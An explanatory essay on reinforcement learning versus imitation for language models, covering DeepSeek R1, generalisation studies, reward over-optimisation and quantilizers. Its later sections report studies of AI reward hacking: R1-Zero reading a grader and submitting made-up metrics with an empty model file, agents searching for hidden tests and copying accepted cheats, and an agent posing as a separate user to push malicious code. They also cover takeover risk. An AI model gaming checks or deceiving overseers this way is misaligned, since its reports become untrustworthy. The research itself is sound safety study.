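Here r_i is the reward for answer i, std is the standard deviation, and A_i estimates the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four of the 16 answers are correct and correctness is the only reward, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from the question.

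On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The answers also grew much longer, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero still depended on human-written text, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select. Some web pages in that text also contained answers by OpenAI's models.

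### What a few thousand examples repaired

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. The model was also poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, starting with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

People did not solve the problems in these examples. R1-Zero generated solutions, and the researchers kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1 then went through RL on reasoning, with an added reward for keeping to one language, followed by SFT on a broader mixture of tasks and a final round of RL. The table gives scores after each stage:

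| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| American maths competition (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese maths competition (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
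| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

The first examples made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions. It was worse at mathematics, but its 59.0% on AIME was still far above the 15.6% R1-Zero started with. So copying a few thousand solutions that RL had discovered was enough to get much of the improvement. The final R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME but not on the Chinese competition or the science test. Making the output readable may have lowered its scores, since DeepSeek found in a separate test that the language reward slightly reduced performance.

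DeepSeek's researchers chose not to start with human solutions partly because people usually write down a finished argument and leave out the checking and the abandoned attempts. A model that copies them sees few examples of how to notice a mistake. The kart driver's laps had the same defect, since they included few recoveries. The researchers also suspected that human ways of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. Both arguments are plausible, but the table doesn't test them, because its first examples came from R1-Zero, not from people.

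### Does RL generalise better than SFT?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., January 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules could be changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. It trained with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, then was tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". The researchers also changed what the model saw, testing it on red cards after training on black ones, or in other cities after training in New York.

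They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, some SFT. From there, they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computing when the rules changed. The results under the changed conditions were:

| Task and change | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
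| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The rows with new directions count correct steps, and the others count completed tasks. RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the gains from RL in the card game with new values were small. They also depended on a checking program that gave the model feedback and let it revise its answer. RL gained about 6 percentage points there with up to ten checks, but about half a point with only one.

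RL also needed some SFT. Without any, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't extract a result from, and every RL run failed. After too much SFT, the model kept following the old rule, and RL couldn't change that.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the problem to the training prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Every training example had the same instructions, so a model could predict the answers perfectly without using the instructions. The researchers tested this by telling the model to use new names for the moves but scoring it by the old ones. It did about as well as in training, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions. When they gave the four moves different random names in each training example, the model learned to use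 new names too.

Varied instructions don't make a puzzle easier to solve, so Lin and colleagues also added written-out reasoning to the demonstrations. This helped the model with larger grids, more boxes and a fifth card. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on their tests. However, the reasoning came from a model they had trained with RL on the same tasks.

The comparison may also be flawed because RL usually trains on more data than SFT. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and then gave it 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem improved its mathematics about as much as RL did, but helped less on the other tests.

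RL had learned from eight attempts per problem, though, so Hou and colleagues used more solutions for SFT. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, SFT did nearly as well as RL. It did equally well when they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers to match the total number of attempts used in RL. The researchers suggest that many of these wrong attempts contained correct steps. When a tenth of the solutions came from a stronger model and the rest from the RL-trained one, SFT did better than RL.

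Hou and colleagues attribute this to coverage. They had another model label the methods in the solutions, and found that larger datasets included more of the rare methods, which helped on other tests. But some of the measured differences may reflect the form of the answers more than the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, one SFT model scored 1.1%, well below random guessing, while the RL model scored 45.7%.

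These replies show that SFT can generalise well if the examples are varied enough. They are weaker evidence about human demonstrations, because the successful examples came mostly from models already trained with RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons often put SFT at a disadvantage by using short training runs or leaving out long written reasoning.

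RL also damages existing abilities less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL preserved more of a model's earlier knowledge when both methods did equally well on a new task. The further the model's behaviour on the new task moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot. RL reweights answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's original behaviour. SFT trains the model towards someone else's answers, which may differ from its own in ways that don't affect correctness.

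*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Models trained on mathematics with RL kept or improved their other skills, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning. This may also be why Hou and colleagues got better results from the RL-trained version of the same model than from a stronger but less similar one.

### Does RL create abilities or select them?

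If RL only reweights answers a model can already give, human text may still determine what the model can do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL is limited in this way by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, with many attempts at each problem.

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, its average score has risen from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, though, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both (its chance of solving each is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%), while the RL model solves only one.

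Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. RL models did better with one or a few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. One pretrained model produced at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved on a school mathematics test. In programming, passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

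SFT on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score however many attempts the model was given. Here, copying added something that RL did not, provided there was a better demonstrator to copy. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the RL methods of the time and suggested that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many steps might change it.

Later results are mixed on whether RL teaches models new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short RL training helped mostly by improving the model's formatting, but longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models much better at separate mathematical skills, but their accuracy stayed near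 zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

On the other side, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives too much credit for correct answers with bad reasoning, and proposes a measure that requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, found that RL raised scores at every number of attempts tested and let the agent solve tasks it had not solved before. An earlier project, ProRL, trained a model for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model solved new problems in some difficult areas but stopped improving in others.

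Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict definition, under which RL creates an ability only if the original model could never solve the problem, no matter how many times it tried. But language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so almost any model could write any solution with unlimited attempts.

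*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can make a solution likely that was previously too rare to find, by making the individual steps more reliable. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. For most purposes the complete solution is new, even though the model could already do each step.

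Whether a model can learn to combine steps this way may depend on its demonstrations. *Select and Improve* (2026) used RL to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems in which each result fed into the next. RL greatly improved performance if SFT had included some two-part chains, but didn't help at all if SFT had covered only the separate skills. The paper notes that RL did teach such combinations in another experiment, so examples aren't always necessary.

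RL also can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes addressing this with a planned sequence of training problems. Another option is to do more cloning before RL begins. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which adding a training stage between pretraining and RL improved results on hard, unfamiliar problems by 10.8% over RL alone, with the same amount of compute.

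The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, concludes that RL mostly improves selection on problems where a model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach. The question was still open in October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cited several experiments in which RL's effect was concentrated in a few decisions per answer. At those points, replacing the original model's choices with the RL model's recovered most of the improvement. Many of the experiments in this dispute used small models and short training, so they are weak evidence about what RL can do at the largest scale.

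### What people still supply

According to the developer DeepSeek, people's main contribution to its RL on reasoning in 2025 was problems with checkable answers, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it was too difficult to check automatically whether they were correct.

DeepSeek also automated some of the judging. It trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and used V3 to choose the better answer in each pair, whereas contractors had ranked the answers for InstructGPT.

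People still wrote demonstrations for tasks without a reliable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that for tasks that are hard to score, such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotation to create examples for supervised fine-tuning, then ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes using demonstrations instead of an automatic check to teach a model to reason on such tasks.

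The value of demonstrations before RL also depends on the model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that SFT helps later RL mainly when the pretrained model is weak and can do harm when it is strong. It also describes an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning, presumably by showing it the form an answer should take. A strong pretrained model may therefore need few new demonstrations for problems whose answers a program can check, though it has already learned from trillions of words written by people.

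## What can go wrong when reward replaces imitation?

Some rewards are exact, such as a program's check of a sum, but most only approximate what people want. Behaviour cloning doesn't use a reward, so errors in one can't affect it. In situations like those in the demonstrations, a clone does roughly what people did, about as often as they did it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even when it scores well only because the reward overrates it.

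*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what its designers meant it to measure. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and scored more by repeatedly circling through the same boost than it could by finishing the race. A clone of ordinary players would have raced as they did.

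### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Reward hacking can also make an existing mistake more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. After supervised training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper one in 14.1%. It then practised with a reward from Robometer, a network that looks at eight images of an attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded. Other copies of the policy practised with different rewards:

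| Reward during practice | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back in the images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The results were similar on a real arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after practice with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after practice with the simulator's record.

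Robometer had seemed accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures got almost nowhere, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Training with a KL penalty favours every outcome that scores well, including the wrong-drawer attempts. Suppose it doubles the weight of successes and wrong-drawer attempts relative to all other attempts. Success then rises from 17% to 26%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 21%, and the share of attempts that made no progress falls.

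The last row of the table shows a fix. Luo and colleagues redrew the images, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then had Robometer score them. Opening the upper drawer no longer counted as progress, so practice no longer reinforced it.

### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained harder against a learned reward. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the answers.

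They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The improvement in the gold score closely followed these formulas:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\quad R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad \text{RL:}\quad R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

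The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 points when d = 2.5. At d = 5 the gain has disappeared, although the small reward model's score has kept rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Random errors alone wouldn't cause this decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average then has an expected quality two points above average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but choosing higher-scoring answers still raises quality. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently among the highest-scoring answers, for example because those answers are unlike the ones the reward model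 learned from.

Training on a flawed reward doesn't always lower true success. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward still ranks answers correctly if it overrates them all by the same amount. In the drawer task, true success kept rising along with the wrong-drawer failures, so a developer who watched only for falling success would have missed the problem.

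Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in RL also fits methods that train a policy directly on human preferences.

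Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation achieves nothing and may do harm. More data helps only slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 40%. The formula closely fitted the experimental results, though the experiments also used a large reward model in place of people.

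The same rise and fall appears when a language model acts as the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, and a weaker judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the weaker judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

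The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. Leaving out about half shrank the drop on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

### Cheating by frontier models

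*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Each model worked on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Every task had an honest solution, but the models could also find shortcuts, such as a file that contained the answers. A program that the models could not access checked the results, and logs of every command showed how the models had obtained them.

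In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the checking program, which only looked for three numbers in a report and a saved model file. It then made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file.

R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of cases, the highest rate of any model. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same pretrained model but was later trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, cheated in 0.6%. This suggests that RL encourages cheating, but the two models' training also differed in other ways. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o cheated in 0.9% of cases and o3, which had much more RL, in 11.8%. But RL doesn't make cheating inevitable. Claude Opus 4.5, for which RL was one part of a broader training process, never cheated on the standard tasks. On harder versions, it cheated in 1.2% of cases, while R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%.

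*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every coding model it tested tried to look up answers to hard problems instead of working them out. Some searched a project's history for the official fix, and others searched the computer for hidden tests. The paper suggests that the models learned this during RL in environments that leaked the answers. It did not test OpenAI's GPT models.

### Quantilizers: choosing among the best human-like actions

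Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a compromise between imitation and optimisation, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as a clone that acts roughly as people do, ranks the baseline's possible actions by their score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random. With q = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimiser restricted to things people might do.

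This limits the harm that errors in the score can cause. Let D(a) be the probability that the baseline takes action a. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under the baseline, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to one. All other actions get a probability of zero. The quantilizer's probability for any action, Q(a), is therefore at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm from an action that the score leaves out, and is never negative, then

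$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. Suppose the baseline is a clone that chooses with equal probability among 1,000 plans, one of which would cause 1,000 units of harm. Its expected harm is 1 unit. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses at random among the 100 highest-scoring plans. If the harmful plan is one of them, the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time, and the expected harm is 10 units. An optimiser that always takes the highest-scoring plan could cause the full 1,000 units.

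A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never makes an action more than ten times as likely as it is under the imitation policy, however wrong the score is. A KL penalty sets no such limit, so a large enough error in the score can make a very rare action almost certain.

But ten times the baseline's harm may still be too much. If the baseline causes a disaster 5% of the time, the bound allows the quantilizer to cause one 50% of the time. With q = 0.01, it allows a disaster every time. The score may also favour harmful actions. In the drawer task, successes and wrong-drawer failures together made up 31.3% of the original policy's attempts. If a quantilizer kept exactly those attempts because they scored highest, it would open the wrong drawer 45% of the time, up from 14.1%.

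The bound also weakens if the quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of three steps up to 1,000 times as likely as the baseline does. This matters when individually harmless steps are harmful in combination. MIRI likewise notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

In the companion essay *when to use quantilization*, Carey explains that the designer must put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. If the designer forgets to penalise a failure, quantilization relies on the demonstrators rarely causing it. Its guarantee also assumes that the score doesn't greatly underrate good actions. If the score could be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has a guaranteed minimum performance.

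Carey tested the idea by ranking human recordings of three simulated tasks with a deliberately flawed reward and cloning the best ones. This is the filtering described earlier, so developers who clone only their highest-scoring recordings are already using a rough quantilizer. Policies trained by RL exploited the flaws and did worse than the quantilizers on all three tasks. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain cloning on two of the tasks. They clearly beat it only on the third, where a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and only when they used the best 1% of recordings.

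### Imitation can spread cheating too

People also cheat, and a clone trained on recordings of them can learn to cheat too. Language models can also pick up bad behaviour from examples they see while working, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents.

The agents wrote code to pass a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer. They had instructions not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone.

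Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this in further experiments to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. After a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

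In a more controlled experiment, Vaid chose what the record contained. One accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating to 20% when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% of agents still cheated when the record showed that it had.

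Cheating also spread from agent to agent. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show the agents a method that works. The experiments support both explanations, since the label made a large difference but many agents also copied rejected cheats. The agents were also trying to get their own code accepted, so they were not purely imitating. Vaid leaves open whether training on such records would make the cheating permanent. The risk is that if a developer clones every attempt that passes an automatic test, and some of those attempts cheated, the clone will learn to cheat.

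### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RL from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, believes that training for high scores could end in disaster. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

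Christiano argues that training rewards AI systems for scoring well, which is different from wanting to help people, and that more capable systems find more ways to game the scoring. His example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a public website during a safety evaluation. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, the agent posed as a separate user to make the code seem reasonable.

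Thaman's results support a more optimistic view, although the paper predates the lectures and doesn't discuss takeovers. Three safeguards cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%: protecting the grading files, checking each step and limiting which files the models could read. The models still completed about as many tasks (82.8%, compared with 83.2% before). On this view, reward hacking is largely an engineering problem that developers can fix by building better tests. Claude Opus 5.5's honesty in Vaid's experiments also shows that a capable model won't necessarily cheat when cheating is easy.

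Christiano accepts part of this. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Thaman also expects such protections to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether graders can keep up with the systems they grade. Existing experiments can't settle this, because researchers could count only the cheating they recognised.
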